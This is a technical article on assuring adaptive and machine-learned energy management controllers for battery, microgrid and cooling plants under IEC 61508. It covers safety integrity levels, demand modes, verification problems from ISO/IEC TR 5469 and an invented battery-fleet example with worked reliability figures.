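# Assuring adaptive and learning-based energy management controllers under IEC 61508

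## Energy management controllers and the basic terms of IEC 61508

An energy management controller is software that sets how equipment stores, produces or consumes power to meet demand at low cost. In a battery storage plant, it sets the charging or discharging power. In a microgrid, a local network that can run apart from the public grid, it divides the load among generators, solar panels, batteries and the grid connection. In a cooling plant, it sets the temperature of the chilled water and how many chillers and fans run. Engineers have traditionally written the controller's behaviour as rules. Some suppliers now train the controller on data instead, and a few continue training it while it is in service.

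IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment acting correctly and at the right time. It developed around software that engineers specify in advance, test, and then leave unchanged. A learned controller fits that pattern badly, and the question is what kinds of evidence could compensate.

### The layers of an energy plant

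The energy management controller is the slow, top layer of the control system. In a battery plant, it reads prices, forecasts and the battery's state of charge. Every few seconds or minutes, it sends a power command to the inverter, which converts between the battery's direct current and the grid's alternating current.

The battery management system sits beneath the energy management controller. *Functional Safety Verification of the SIRIH₂ Hybrid Hydrogen Fuel Cell and Battery*, Ribic's master's thesis on a transportable power unit, describes a system that measures cell voltages, module temperatures and current, determines which operating conditions are permissible, and in an extreme case disconnects all or part of the battery. Cutting the current when a cell overheats can prevent a fire, but some of the system's other tasks, such as balancing charge between cells to preserve capacity, have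 little to do with safety.

The protection system is separate equipment that trips or disconnects the plant when a value such as cell voltage or temperature crosses its limit. Where a manufacturer builds the trip into the battery management system, the trip functions count as protection but the balancing does not. Breakers and contactors, at the lowest level, are switches that interrupt the current when they receive a signal from a higher level.

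| Layer | Battery plant | Microgrid | Cooling plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy management controller | Charging and discharging power | Output of each source, imports, which loads to drop | Water temperature, number of chillers running |
| Equipment-level control | Battery management system, inverter control | Generator governors, inverter control | Each chiller's own controller |
| Protection system | Trips on cell voltage, temperature, current | Relays for overcurrent, voltage and frequency | Refrigerant pressure and freezing cut-outs |
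| Switching device | Contactors, breakers | Breakers | Compressor contactors, breakers |

Commands travel down this stack, and a lower layer can overrule a higher one. If the controller requests more current than the cells can take, the battery management system should block the command, and if it does not, the protection system should trip. These layers protect less well against a series of commands that are each permissible. A controller that cycles a battery hard through a hot afternoon may bring the cells to their temperature limit without ever issuing a forbidden command.

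### Rules, adaptation and learning

A fixed-rule controller follows the rules its developers wrote. A battery controller, for example, might charge the battery whenever the electricity price falls below one set figure, discharge it whenever the price rises above another, and otherwise leave it idle.

An adaptive controller changes its own parameters during operation by a stated rule. Take a battery controller that lowers its maximum power as the cells age. It keeps an estimate *R* of the battery's internal resistance, and each time it observes a current *I* and a voltage drop *V* it applies the update

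*R*(new) = *R* + *g* · (*V* − *R* · *I*) · *I*

where *g* is a small positive constant. The term in brackets is the error in the predicted voltage drop, so the estimate moves towards whatever value would have predicted it. Nobody knows beforehand what *R* will be in year six, but everyone can read the rule that will produce it.

A learned controller has no such readable rule behind its behaviour, which comes from training on data or from trial and error. It is a frozen controller if its parameters no longer change after release. For example, a supplier might train a neural network on a simulated microgrid and then ship it with its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) locked. A frozen controller's commands still vary with its inputs. If the supplier retrains the network every quarter, each version is a new controller, and old test results apply to it only indirectly.

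Online learning means that training continues in service. A cooling-plant controller that learns online would keep adjusting its weights using the plant's electricity meter readings, so its weights in August would differ from those that passed the acceptance test in March. The adaptive battery controller above also changes in service, but it alters only a single number with a physical meaning, whereas online learning may change any part of a controller's behaviour.

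### What IEC 61508 covers

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998. The second edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), has seven parts, and in February 2025 the commission circulated a draft of the third for a vote. Committees in particular sectors derive their own standards from this general one, which applies directly where they have not. Ribic considers it particularly relevant to stationary batteries because they often fall outside the automotive and other sector standards.

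Equipment under control (EUC) is the IEC's term for the plant whose hazards must be managed, which here means the cells, the inverter and the cabling. The EUC control system runs that plant in normal operation, and an energy management controller is part of it. A safety-related system carries out safety functions. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, points out that the EUC control system may also be a safety-related system, but the EUC itself never is. The 2010 edition expressly covers both control systems and protection systems, so being part of a control system does not exempt a controller from the standard.

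A safety function is an action that brings the plant to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to one specific hazardous event. An example is "open the contactors when any cell passes 60 °C". Some protective devices do not fit this definition. Ladkin's example is a car's airbag, which protects people but does not return the crashed car to a safe state. He suggests treating such devices as honorary safety functions. Fire suppression in a battery container is similar because it limits the damage from a fire that has already begun.

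The two editions also define harm differently, which matters for batteries. According to Ladkin, the first edition defined harm as injury to people, whether direct or through damage to property or the environment, and a hazardous event as one that results in harm. The later definitions appear in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical national edition of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI and functional safety. They count damage to property itself as harm, and a hazardous event as one that *may* result in harm. If a battery container burns out and nobody's health suffers, even indirectly, the damage is harm only under the later definition.

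### Random and systematic failure

Random failures come from wear, as when a relay contact welds shut or a sensor drifts. Nobody can predict when one will occur, but engineers can estimate the failure rate from many similar parts. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a wrong threshold in the specification or an error in the code, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions do. Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation can remove the cause.

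According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, the discipline concentrated on random hardware failure when safety functions consisted only of hardware, and turned to systematic failure as software took over those functions. The distinction matters to anyone who runs many copies of one product, because random failures affect individual units, while a systematic fault is present in every copy from the start. Undesirable behaviour in a learned controller is systematic, even when it looks erratic from outside.

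### Safety integrity levels and modes of operation

A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four bands for how often a safety function may fail dangerously, with SIL 4 the strictest. A SIL applies to a function rather than a device, as Ribic stresses, so the phrase "a SIL 2 battery management system" is imprecise. The overheating trip may meet SIL 2 while the charge estimate in the same device has no SIL.

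How to measure the failures depends on how often the function has to act, which is the demand rate. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) sets out the three modes of the 2010 edition:

- In low-demand mode the function acts only on demand, and demands come no more than once a year. Intertek's example is a household smoke alarm, which senses all the time but may never have to sound.
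- In high-demand mode the function again acts only on demand, but demands come more than once a year.
- In continuous mode the function keeps the plant safe as part of normal operation. Burner control in a furnace, which appears among the examples in Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, fits this description.

For low-demand mode, the measure is the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function does not act when called on. For the other two modes, it is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH). The table below gives the bands from the 2010 edition, as Intertek reproduces them. The last column converts the hourly figures to a mean time between dangerous failures, using 8,760 hours per year.

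| SIL | Low demand: average PFD | High demand or continuous: PFH | PFH as mean time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 114 years |

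The two scales roughly match at one demand a year. If a function with a PFD of 0.1 is demanded once a year, it allows 0.1 hazardous events a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is close to the upper limit of SIL 1 in the hourly column.

Older certificates may rest on a narrower definition of low demand. The definition in Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation And High Demand Or Continuous Mode Of Operation?*, an extract from 2005 IEC guidance, also required demands to be no more than twice as frequent as proof tests. A proof test is a periodic check for unnoticed failures, like pressing the test button on a smoke alarm. Under that definition, a function tested every four years was not in low-demand mode if demands came more than once every two years.

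The IEC accepts no claim below the lower limits of SIL 4, which are 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour, for a safety function on a single safety-related system. Adding a redundant channel does not lift this restriction, because a single system may contain several channels. The IEC notes that a simple design might do better, and describes the limits as what relatively complex systems, including programmable electronics, can currently achieve.

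The IEC acknowledges that the probability of systematic failure cannot in general be quantified, but it lets a developer treat the numerical target as met once the system satisfies every requirement of the standard. A SIL claim for software is therefore mostly a claim about how people specified, built and checked it. Nobody has measured the software's failure rate, as one might for a relay.

### Black-box verification

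Black-box verification means checking a system only through its inputs and outputs. For an energy management controller, the tester supplies prices, forecasts, temperatures and states of charge, usually from a simulated plant, and examines the commands the controller returns.

A buyer often cannot inspect how a controller works. The supplier may treat the source code, training data and weights as trade secrets, or may run the controller on its own servers and deliver only commands. An independent assessor can sometimes negotiate access, but access reveals less about a learned controller than about ordinary code. A neural network's weights are a long list of numbers, in which no line corresponds to "stop charging when hot". The introduction to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text states that it is difficult to explain why functions realised with machine learning behave in a particular manner,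 and difficult to guarantee their performance.

Testers cannot try every case. If a controller reads twenty quantities and a tester tries only ten values of each, there are 10²⁰ combinations. Running them at a million tests a second would take about three million years, even ignoring the order in which situations occur. The tester therefore has to sample, and the value of the sample depends on the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of situations the controller meets in service. If the tests follow a different distribution, engineers call the mismatch distribution shift, and good test results may be a poor guide to performance in service. A new electricity tariff alone can cause such a shift, because it changes when and how hard a battery charges.

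### An invented battery fleet

The following plant and its figures are invented. The operator has 500 identical units, each a battery with a capacity of 1 MWh and a maximum power of 500 kW. A learned controller sets each battery's power once a minute. A separate protection system disconnects the battery when a cell crosses its voltage or temperature limit. The protection system has an average PFD of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band, and technicians proof-test it once a year.

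One minute at full power moves about 8.3 kWh, less than one per cent of the battery's capacity, so a single bad command does little by itself. Dangerous behaviour here comes from sequences of commands. If the battery is 95 per cent full, for example, six minutes of charging at full power will fill it (ignoring losses). Each controller issues 525,600 commands a year, and the fleet issues about 263 million.

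The average PFD follows from the failure rate and the test interval if the protection system has a single channel, its hardware fails dangerously and unnoticed at a constant rate λ, and the yearly test finds every such failure. The chance that the system has failed then rises from zero just after a test to about λ*T* just before the next, where *T* is the interval between tests, and the average is λ*T*/2. An average of 0.005 with *T* of one year gives λ = 0.01 a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. At any moment, an average of 2.5 units in the fleet have protection that would not act.

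Whether that leads to harm depends on the demand rate. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, again an extract from IEC guidance, relates the PFD that a function needs to two quantities, the demand rate and the tolerable rate of hazardous events. While demands are rare the relation is a simple product:

hazardous events per year = demands per year × average PFD

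If each unit reaches a limit once in ten years, the fleet produces 50 demands a year, and the protection fails on an average of one every four years.

If the controller instead drives each battery to a limit once a month, multiplying the demand rate by the probability of failure on demand no longer gives the rate of hazardous events. The next demand usually exposes a failed protection system before the yearly test does, so the rate levels off near λ. For the fleet, that is close to five events a year, nearly twenty times as many as before, with the same protection hardware. Monthly demands also take the function out of low-demand mode, so its failure rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour must be compared with the hourly column, where it meets SIL 1 instead of SIL 2.

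## What IEC 61508 presumes about software behaviour

Part 3 of IEC 61508 contains the software requirements. According to its abstract (IEC, 2010), it applies to any software that forms part of a safety-related system or is used to develop one. Developers must specify the software's safety functions and its systematic capability, which is the degree of confidence that design faults will not defeat a function of a given SIL. An energy management controller with no safety function falls outside Part 3. But suppose the operator of the invented battery fleet gives the controller the safety function of commanding no more than 100 kW in either direction while the hottest cell is at 50 °C or above. The separate protection system still trips at 60 °C.

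Engineers draw the software lifecycle as a V. Lundteigen's textbook chapter *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* (Norwegian University of Science and Technology) puts requirements, architecture and module design on the descending side, coding at the bottom, and module, integration and whole-system tests on the ascending side. Verification compares each phase's output with its input. Validation assesses how well the finished software meets the plant's needs.

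### Specification and architecture

The software safety requirements specification comes first. Lundteigen describes it as the contract between the system requirements and the software design. It lists the safety functions, the behaviour in each operating mode, the response times, the safe state, and what the software must do with an invalid reading. IEC 61508 presumes that people can write all of this down before they build the software.

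A 50 °C limit on cell temperature is easy to specify, because temperature is measured and a breach is easy to recognise. Specifying what a camera must detect as a pedestrian is harder. The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469 uses this example and raises the question of how to define every case, such as a person in a wheelchair. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes closed environments, whose scenarios people can specify in advance, from open ones, where they cannot. A battery plant has features of both. Physics bounds the cell voltages and temperatures, but nobody can list every sequence of prices, weather and grid faults that might lead a battery towards its limits. The specification can state a limit and still leave open how the controller should behave in the hours before the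 battery reaches it, and a learned controller's behaviour in those hours comes from its training.

The adaptive controller that estimates the battery's resistance *R* fits the standard's presumptions better, because its developers can specify the update rule, the starting value and the range in which *R* must stay. They then have to show that the 50 °C rule holds for every value in that range.

In the architecture phase, the developers divide the software into parts and assign each requirement to a part. Lundteigen follows one requirement, that the software must trip a reactor on high pressure, down to a single pressure transmitter on one channel of one input card. An engineer can follow such a chain in either direction, which functional-safety engineers call traceability. A rule-based battery controller would also be traceable, because one module reads the temperatures, another picks the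 highest, and a third caps the power. In a neural network, almost any weight may influence almost any command, so no identifiable part contains the 50 °C rule.

The program that runs the network causes less trouble. An annex to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text reviews the techniques in Part 3 one by one and finds that error-detecting codes, fixed memory allocation and guaranteed cycle times suit AI software as well as any other. Coding standards suit the reusable libraries but are very difficult to apply to the trained model. As an example of how strict such rules can be, Lundteigen cites ABB's manual for its safety controllers, which bans loops in one programming language for SIL applications. Restrictions like this make code easy to check, but a supplier could write the code around a network to the strictest standard and still know little about what the network will command.

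### Testing and validation

Module testing presumes parts small enough to have their own specifications. In the rule-based controller, a tester can feed temperatures to the module that picks the highest and check its output. Integration tests then join the modules, first in software and later on the hardware. A trained network has no comparable part to test alone, so the first test of the network is already a test of nearly all its behaviour.

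Part 3 also lists measures of structural coverage, such as the share of statements or branches that the tests have executed. These measures are informative in ordinary code because each branch corresponds to a case that a programmer distinguished. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, however, deep neural networks typically have no branching statements. A single arbitrary input can therefore execute every line that evaluates the network, giving full coverage without showing how the network responds to hot cells.

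In the draft third edition, the IEC places the validation plan directly after the requirements specification and before design, so that developers set the pass criteria before they have a product to defend. Such criteria presume a test oracle, the technical report's term for a means of determining whether a result is right. The oracle for the 50 °C rule is simple, but nobody has one for judging whether charging at 300 kW at two in the afternoon was sensible preparation for the evening. The report acknowledges that engineers struggle to construct reliable oracles for systems trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error. It suggests comparing the system with a well-tested alternative, but warns that two systems trained on the same data are likely to have the same gaps.

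Finally, validation assumes that the software in service is the same software that passed the test. This remains true if the controller is frozen, but not if it learns online, because its first update after the test changes the software.

### One parameter update in the modification procedure

IEC 61508 allows software to change after release if people manage each change. Lundteigen says the purpose of this management is to reveal any reason not to make the change. The team often has to return to an earlier phase of the lifecycle. Even changing one setpoint may require the team to review the hazard and risk assessment again.

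Suppose that each of the 500 battery controllers learns online and adjusts its weights every night from the day's results. At two o'clock one morning, one controller changes a single weight from 0.412 to 0.415. The techniques in Part 3's table on modification would then apply as follows, again with invented figures:

1. Impact analysis establishes which functions the change affects. The weight may influence any command, so the analyst has to assume that it affects all of them, including the 50 °C rule.
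2. Re-verification covers the changed module and every module it affects. Here the changed module is the whole network. The reviewer has no revised design to compare it with, only a number that the training algorithm produced.
3. Regression validation repeats earlier tests to find out whether behaviour that should have stayed the same did so. If the test suite simulates 10,000 days of operation and each takes ten seconds to compute, the suite runs for about 28 hours. The next update arrives after 24.
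4. Configuration management records which version runs where. Each unit learns from its own data, so the fleet produces 182,500 versions a year.

About 580 machines running constantly could test every version, which would solve the third difficulty, but someone would still have to analyse each update's impact and decide whether a failed test matters. More computers would also not settle when an update should take effect. If it takes effect before the procedure ends, the plant runs on software that nobody has assessed. If it waits for approval, the controller cannot change until then, and the operator has a series of releases instead of online learning.

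*AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024), a set of slides from two Norwegian research institutions, includes Flehmig's proposal to wait for approval. In his concept, one component monitors the AI for drift and declining performance. A second component, under a human supervisor's control, retrains the model offline and supplies a re-verified replacement. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text likewise recommends that developers foresee what might trigger a change and agree in advance on a protocol for it, an approach that would suit a supplier who retrains every quarter.

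A supplier could argue that a network's weights are variables and the learning algorithm is the fixed software. Developers already treat the adaptive controller's *R* as a variable, like the count in a timer. It changes in service, but they validate the controller over the whole permitted range rather than put each new value through the modification procedure. The argument is formally sound, but it obliges the supplier to show that the 50 °C rule holds for every set of weights the algorithm could reach. Tests at closely spaced values come close to showing this for *R*, which is a single number between 20 and 40 milliohms, but no test campaign could do so for 10,000 weights. The technical report warns that continuous improvement undermines verification and validation because behaviour moves away from what people tested, and its example classification allows learning in service only where the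 AI has no influence on a safety function.

### Verification and the grading of techniques

Verification is the last lifecycle clause in Part 3, but it applies to every phase. It presumes that each phase produces something a reviewer can read, such as an architecture to compare with the requirements or code to compare with the design. Training turns data into weights without producing anything in between to review. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, formal proof is possible to some extent but hardly feasible for a whole AI application, and static analysis, which examines code without running it, is harder for models than for libraries.

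Part 3 supplies tables of techniques for each phase and rates every technique at each SIL. Lundteigen explains what the ratings mean. A developer must explain the omission of a "highly recommended" technique but may replace a "recommended" one with something of similar capability without explanation. A dash means no recommendation for or against. "Not recommended" is strong advice against a technique, and a developer who uses it anyway should justify the choice. Rigour rises with the SIL. For example, checks on error-prone programming constructs have a dash at SIL 1 and SIL 2 but are highly recommended at SIL 3 and SIL 4.

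The standard grades effort in this way because engineers cannot readily measure systematic failures the way they measure a relay's wear. How often a software fault causes a failure depends on how often the plant triggers it, and a new program has no service history. Building one would take too long. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives a figure of 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours for SIL 4. That is about 34,000 years for one battery unit, or 68 years for the fleet of 500, and a software update can make the accumulated hours irrelevant. Part 3 therefore prescribes methods of work. According to Lundteigen, their purpose is to keep the effect of systematic faults negligible relative to the SIL.

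IEC 61508's approach to software depends on techniques that catch the faults people introduce. It is reasonable to expect this for hand-written software, because many faults come from misread requirements and coding slips, which reviews, strictly typed languages and module tests are designed to catch. A learned controller's dangerous faults are more likely to come from missing data or a badly chosen reward, and a strictly typed language will not catch these.

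*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) concludes that choosing measures by SIL can hardly carry over to machine learning. It proposes an assurance case instead, a reasoned argument that the measures chosen for a particular system are sufficient. Myklebust and colleagues also favour this approach, and compare it to arguing in a court of law. Its drawback is a less uniform standard of proof, because an assessor must judge each argument on its merits, whereas the tables in IEC 61508 apply equally to every developer. The 2022 proposal has been tested only lightly, through discussion in a workshop with industry, accident insurers and members of standards committees. The workshop provided opinions on the usefulness of assurance cases, but no evidence that they expose dangerous controllers.

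### The two entries in Table A.2

Table A.2 of Part 3 rates techniques for software architecture. Two of its rows are relevant to AI, row 5 ("artificial intelligence – fault correction") and row 6 ("dynamic reconfiguration"). *AI at work* (2021) reports that the table makes no recommendation for or against using AI for fault correction at SIL 1. At SIL 2 and above, this use is not recommended, according to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022). *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the restriction on dynamic reconfiguration also begins at SIL 2.

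Both rows are narrower than some writers conclude. Lundteigen states that the 2010 edition does not permit the use of AI, and *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* reads row 5 as covering AI in general. But by Lundteigen's own definition, "not recommended" allows a justified exception. Both rows also concern how a system handles faults, and a learned controller that chooses a charging power does not correct faults.

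Part 7 of the standard describes the AI technique in row 5. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the passage, which calls the technique efficient because "the rules might be derived directly from the specifications and checked against these". This wording suggests an older kind of AI, the expert system, which imitates a specialist's reasoning with explicit rules that a trained network does not contain.

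In the same account, dynamic reconfiguration is a reaction to a fault in the control system. Moving a task from a failed processor to a healthy one would be an example. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) extends the term to learning itself. That is plausible for online learning, where weights change in service, but does not fit a frozen controller, whose training ended before release. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text similarly distinguishes a robot that alters its own weights as it learns from regular updates under a managed process. It adds that both rows are under review for future editions.

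A supplier gains little from the narrow reading. Row 5 of a companion table, C.2, lists the properties that AI makes harder to achieve, and Lundteigen explains why for four of them. Correctness is hard to judge because the specification is implicit in the training data. Nobody can review a trained system for design faults in the usual way. The system is also hard to understand, and it may behave unexpectedly as its performance degrades or where the training data were incomplete. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* adds that AI makes it harder to achieve a design that people can verify and test. These difficulties would affect a charging controller as much as a fault-correcting one. A controller outside row 5 must also still meet every clause on specification, testing and modification.

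According to the same work, the automotive standard ISO 26262 allows AI because it does not mention it. That omission is weak grounds for concluding that AI is allowed if the standard's requirements presume behaviour that the software does not have.

### The verification problems in ISO/IEC TR 5469

Clause 9.2 of the technical report describes five problems in verifying and validating models derived from data. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text explains these problems but does not measure them, so the battery examples below are invented to show how each problem might arise and can't be used to estimate how often it does.

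Models of this kind have no prior specification. The training data and the loss function or reward take its place. Suppose the supplier rewards the battery controller with its revenue, less €150 for every hour in which a cell is above 45 °C. If an hour of full discharge during a price spike overheats a cell but adds €200 of revenue, the controller gets a higher reward by running hot. The supplier meant the €150 as a deterrent, but in effect specified that overheating is acceptable whenever it adds more than €150 of revenue per hour.

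Developers also cannot change one behaviour of a learned controller without risking changes to others. In conventional safety software, each measure against a risk usually works independently, so a tester can check it alone. The rule-based controller, for example, has one line that limits power when cells are hot and another for when they are cold. To make a learned controller limit power more on hot afternoons, the supplier adds examples of hot afternoons and retrains it. But the same weights govern its behaviour on cold mornings, so the new version may charge at a higher current at 2 °C, which can damage lithium-ion cells.

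Test coverage is limited because a network's structure does not match the structure of the problem. The technical report distinguishes tests based on the description of the problem from tests based on the structure of the program. In ordinary software, the two roughly correspond. The 50 °C threshold in the specification reappears as a comparison in the code, and tests at 49.9 and 50.1 °C cover both sides of it. A network's structure does not show where its behaviour changes. Its behaviour might become unsafe at 47.3 °C, and only when the price is high and the battery is nearly empty.

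The controller's outputs are hard to predict, even though the algorithm is often deterministic. It might charge at 400 kW one afternoon and stay idle on another with almost the same price, temperature and state of charge. If a tester replays either afternoon exactly, the controller gives the same command again. Its outputs seem random because it can face a very large number of situations, and small differences between them can change the command. The technical report describes explainable AI, methods that show why a model produced an output, as a future solution and relies for now on systematic processes.

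Drift undermines even a thorough analysis over time. In data drift, the inputs come to differ from the training data, as when technicians fit a new temperature sensor with a different offset. In concept drift, the right response to the same inputs changes. An ageing battery heats up more at a given current, so a charging power that was safe in its first year may be too high in its eighth, at the same temperature and state of charge. Hess and colleagues note that in data-driven control generally, data that were sufficient when collected may later become insufficient. Retraining can remedy this, but each retrained version must go through the modification procedure, so the operator has to choose between letting the controller become outdated and reassessing it repeatedly.

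### Determinism, specifiability and constancy

A controller is deterministic if the same inputs and the same internal state always produce the same command. Its behaviour is specifiable if someone can state in advance what it must do in each situation, in a form that a tester can check. Its behaviour is constant if the relation between inputs and commands stays the same throughout the controller's service life.

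Discussions of AI and functional safety often conflate these properties. Myklebust and colleagues name non-deterministic output as a typical challenge of AI systems, and *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* treats probabilistic behaviour as prohibited by current standards. Neither description fits a typical frozen network, which performs the same arithmetic on the same inputs every time but lacks a specification.

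| Controller | Deterministic | Specified in advance | Constant in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptive, with resistance estimate | Yes | Yes, including the update rule | No |
| Frozen neural network | Usually | Only in part, such as limits on its commands | Yes |
| Online learning with random trials | No | Only in part | No |

The adaptive controller is the reverse case, because it is fully specified but still changes. Suppose *R* is 20 milliohms and the constant *g* in the update rule is 10⁻⁵. At a current of 100 A, the controller predicts a voltage drop of 2.0 V. If it measures 2.5 V, the error is 0.5 V, and the rule gives a new *R* of 0.020 + 10⁻⁵ × 0.5 × 100 = 0.0205 ohms, or 20.5 milliohms. Anyone with a log of the readings can repeat the calculation. If the readings stay the same, each further update closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 25 milliohms,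 the value that gives the correct prediction.

Each property supports different steps in the lifecycle. Determinism lets a tester reproduce a failure. Requirements, traceability and pass criteria all need behaviour that people can specify, and a validation result stays valid only while the controller does not change. Freezing the network's weights therefore keeps test results valid for longer, but the specification remains incomplete. Showing that the network always gives the same output for the same input does not show that the output is safe.

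### A comparison from aviation

Aviation engineers have faced the same question about software that adapts in flight. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a report for the United States Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), examined whether the existing rules for airborne software could cover it. NASA's Langley Research Center first surveyed the technology, and Honeywell then studied certification. The report defined an adaptive system as one that changes its behaviour through active feedback when the system or its environment changes, which covers both the battery controller's resistance estimate and online learning.

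According to the FAA study, safety assurance generally assumes that people can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. IEC 61508 presumes much the same. In aviation, the relevant document is DO-178C, which sets objectives that developers of airborne software must meet. The study presents a taxonomy of adaptive systems and concludes that, because these systems vary so much, deciding which DO-178C objectives apply is extremely difficult for the whole class but possible for a specific system.

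Honeywell therefore studied one example, an adaptive controller. The team examined how engineers could predict and verify its output, and recorded how adaptation affected each DO-178C objective. They also identified further system-level objectives that adequate verification might require. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* places DO-178C among the standards that ban AI at high integrity levels. A blanket ban is hard to reconcile with the FAA study's finding that the answer depends on the type of adaptive system.

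The study's method may be more useful to a battery operator than its conclusion. An assessor would examine one update rule, with its permitted range and its place in the plant, and check whether adaptation affects each requirement in Part 3. The resistance estimate could pass this check. More generally, though, the study describes systems that learn as they execute as potentially less predictable than traditional avionics. Its stated objectives also contrast adaptive systems with deterministic ones, a contrast the resistance estimate does not support.

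The study was preliminary and did not set FAA policy. It reported that adaptive systems had worked effectively in industrial plants and missile guidance but had not yet entered civil aviation. The researchers therefore had no certified civil aircraft system to check their reasoning against.

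## Placing a learned controller inside or outside the safety function

A plant owner can use a learned controller under IEC 61508 in two ways. The owner can give the controller a safety function and claim a SIL for it, or treat the controller as part of the EUC control system, claim no SIL for it, and rely on independent protection to keep the plant safe. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers both routes. Its scope, as given in the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, includes AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control.

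In the hypothetical battery fleet, a rule limits power to 100 kW once the hottest cell reaches 50 °C. If the operator relies on the learned controller to obey this rule, the controller performs a safety function. It issues a command every minute, so the function runs in continuous mode, where SIL 1 requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Part 3 then applies to the whole network, because the rule isn't implemented in a separate module. If the operator relies only on the separate trip at 60 °C, the controller may still follow the 50 °C rule, but the safety calculation doesn't include any risk reduction from it.

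An operator can also move the rule out of the network. A short conventional program between the controller and the inverter could read the cell temperatures and cap the power. That program would implement the safety function and carry the SIL claim, and the network would stay outside the safety function. A safety filter is a more elaborate form of this arrangement.

Which route applies depends on the controller's role in keeping the plant safe, whatever the supplier calls it. In its guidance on control systems at major-hazard sites, HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, counts a system as safety-related if it significantly reduces the risk of a hazard and so helps to make the overall risk tolerable, or if the plant needs it to reach or keep a safe state. A controller sold as optimisation software is therefore safety-related if the operator's risk assessment assumes that it prevents overheating.

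### The limit on claims for an EUC control system

Clause 7.5.2.4 of Part 1 governs control systems that place demands on protection without being safety-related themselves. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To...*, an extract from IEC guidance of 2005, summarises its four conditions:

- The safety calculation allows for a dangerous failure rate above 10⁻⁵ an hour in the control system.
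- The developer adequately demonstrates that the control system achieves the rate allowed.
- The developer determines all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes.
- The control system is separate and independent from every safety-related system.

HSE gives the same limit, and adds that a control system with a lower claimed rate is safety-related if the operator needs that claim to show the risk is tolerable. Both texts are older than the 2010 edition, but that edition still places the upper end of SIL 1 at 10⁻⁵ an hour, so the reasoning holds. Anyone who claimed a lower rate would be claiming SIL 1 performance without having done the work that SIL 1 requires.

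The fleet example assumed that each battery reaches a limit once in ten years. If the controller causes all of these demands, its dangerous failure rate is 1.14 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is just permissible. A supplier who promised one demand in twenty years would be claiming 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, and the operator could not use that figure without treating the controller as safety-related. The controller may still perform that well or better, since the rule restricts only the failure rate that can be claimed for it.

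The operator could assume something worse, such as that the controller drives each battery to its limit once a year, and install protection to match. This makes the control-system route attractive for learned controllers, because a pessimistic assumption about demands requires much less knowledge of the network than a SIL claim does. It still requires some evidence. Instrumentation Tools' *Process control systems*, a post on an engineering forum, lists three kinds of support for a claimed rate: operating experience in a similar application, reliability analysis, and data from industry databases. The post has little authority, but its list shows how few options a supplier has. Databases cover generic equipment and have no entry for a newly trained network. Reliability analysis can estimate how often the controller's hardware fails, but not how often its weights produce a dangerous series of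 commands.

That leaves operating experience as a way to check the assumption. The fleet accumulates 4.38 million unit-hours a year, so a controller that causes demands at a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour would cause about 44 a year. The operator could therefore check the assumption within a year, but only after putting the controller into service. The result would apply only to that version of the controller and to that year's tariffs and weather.

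Even a network that nobody can interpret can meet the condition on failure modes, because the controller acts on the plant only through its power command, which is a single number. The command can be too high or too low, have the wrong sign, arrive late, freeze at an old value or oscillate. Each of these failures can persist for minutes or hours. The list is short because it describes effects at the controller's output and leaves out their causes. A protection engineer can use it to decide what to guard against, but not to estimate how often each failure will happen.

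### Independence between controller and protection

Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD assumes that a demand and a failure of the protection are unrelated. According to HSE, they can be related if the two systems share components, power supplies, wiring routes or rooms, or if the same staff maintain both under the same procedures. HSE's remedies include physical separation and different technology for different protective systems.

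Suppose the controller and the protection system share a temperature sensor, and that the sensor reading too low accounts for half of the protection system's dangerous failures, or 0.005 a year in each unit. A low reading then makes the controller charge hard and also keeps the trip from acting. If every such fault ends in overheating, this cause alone produces 0.005 hazardous events a year in each unit, ten times the 0.0005 given by the simple product, 0.1 demands × 0.005.

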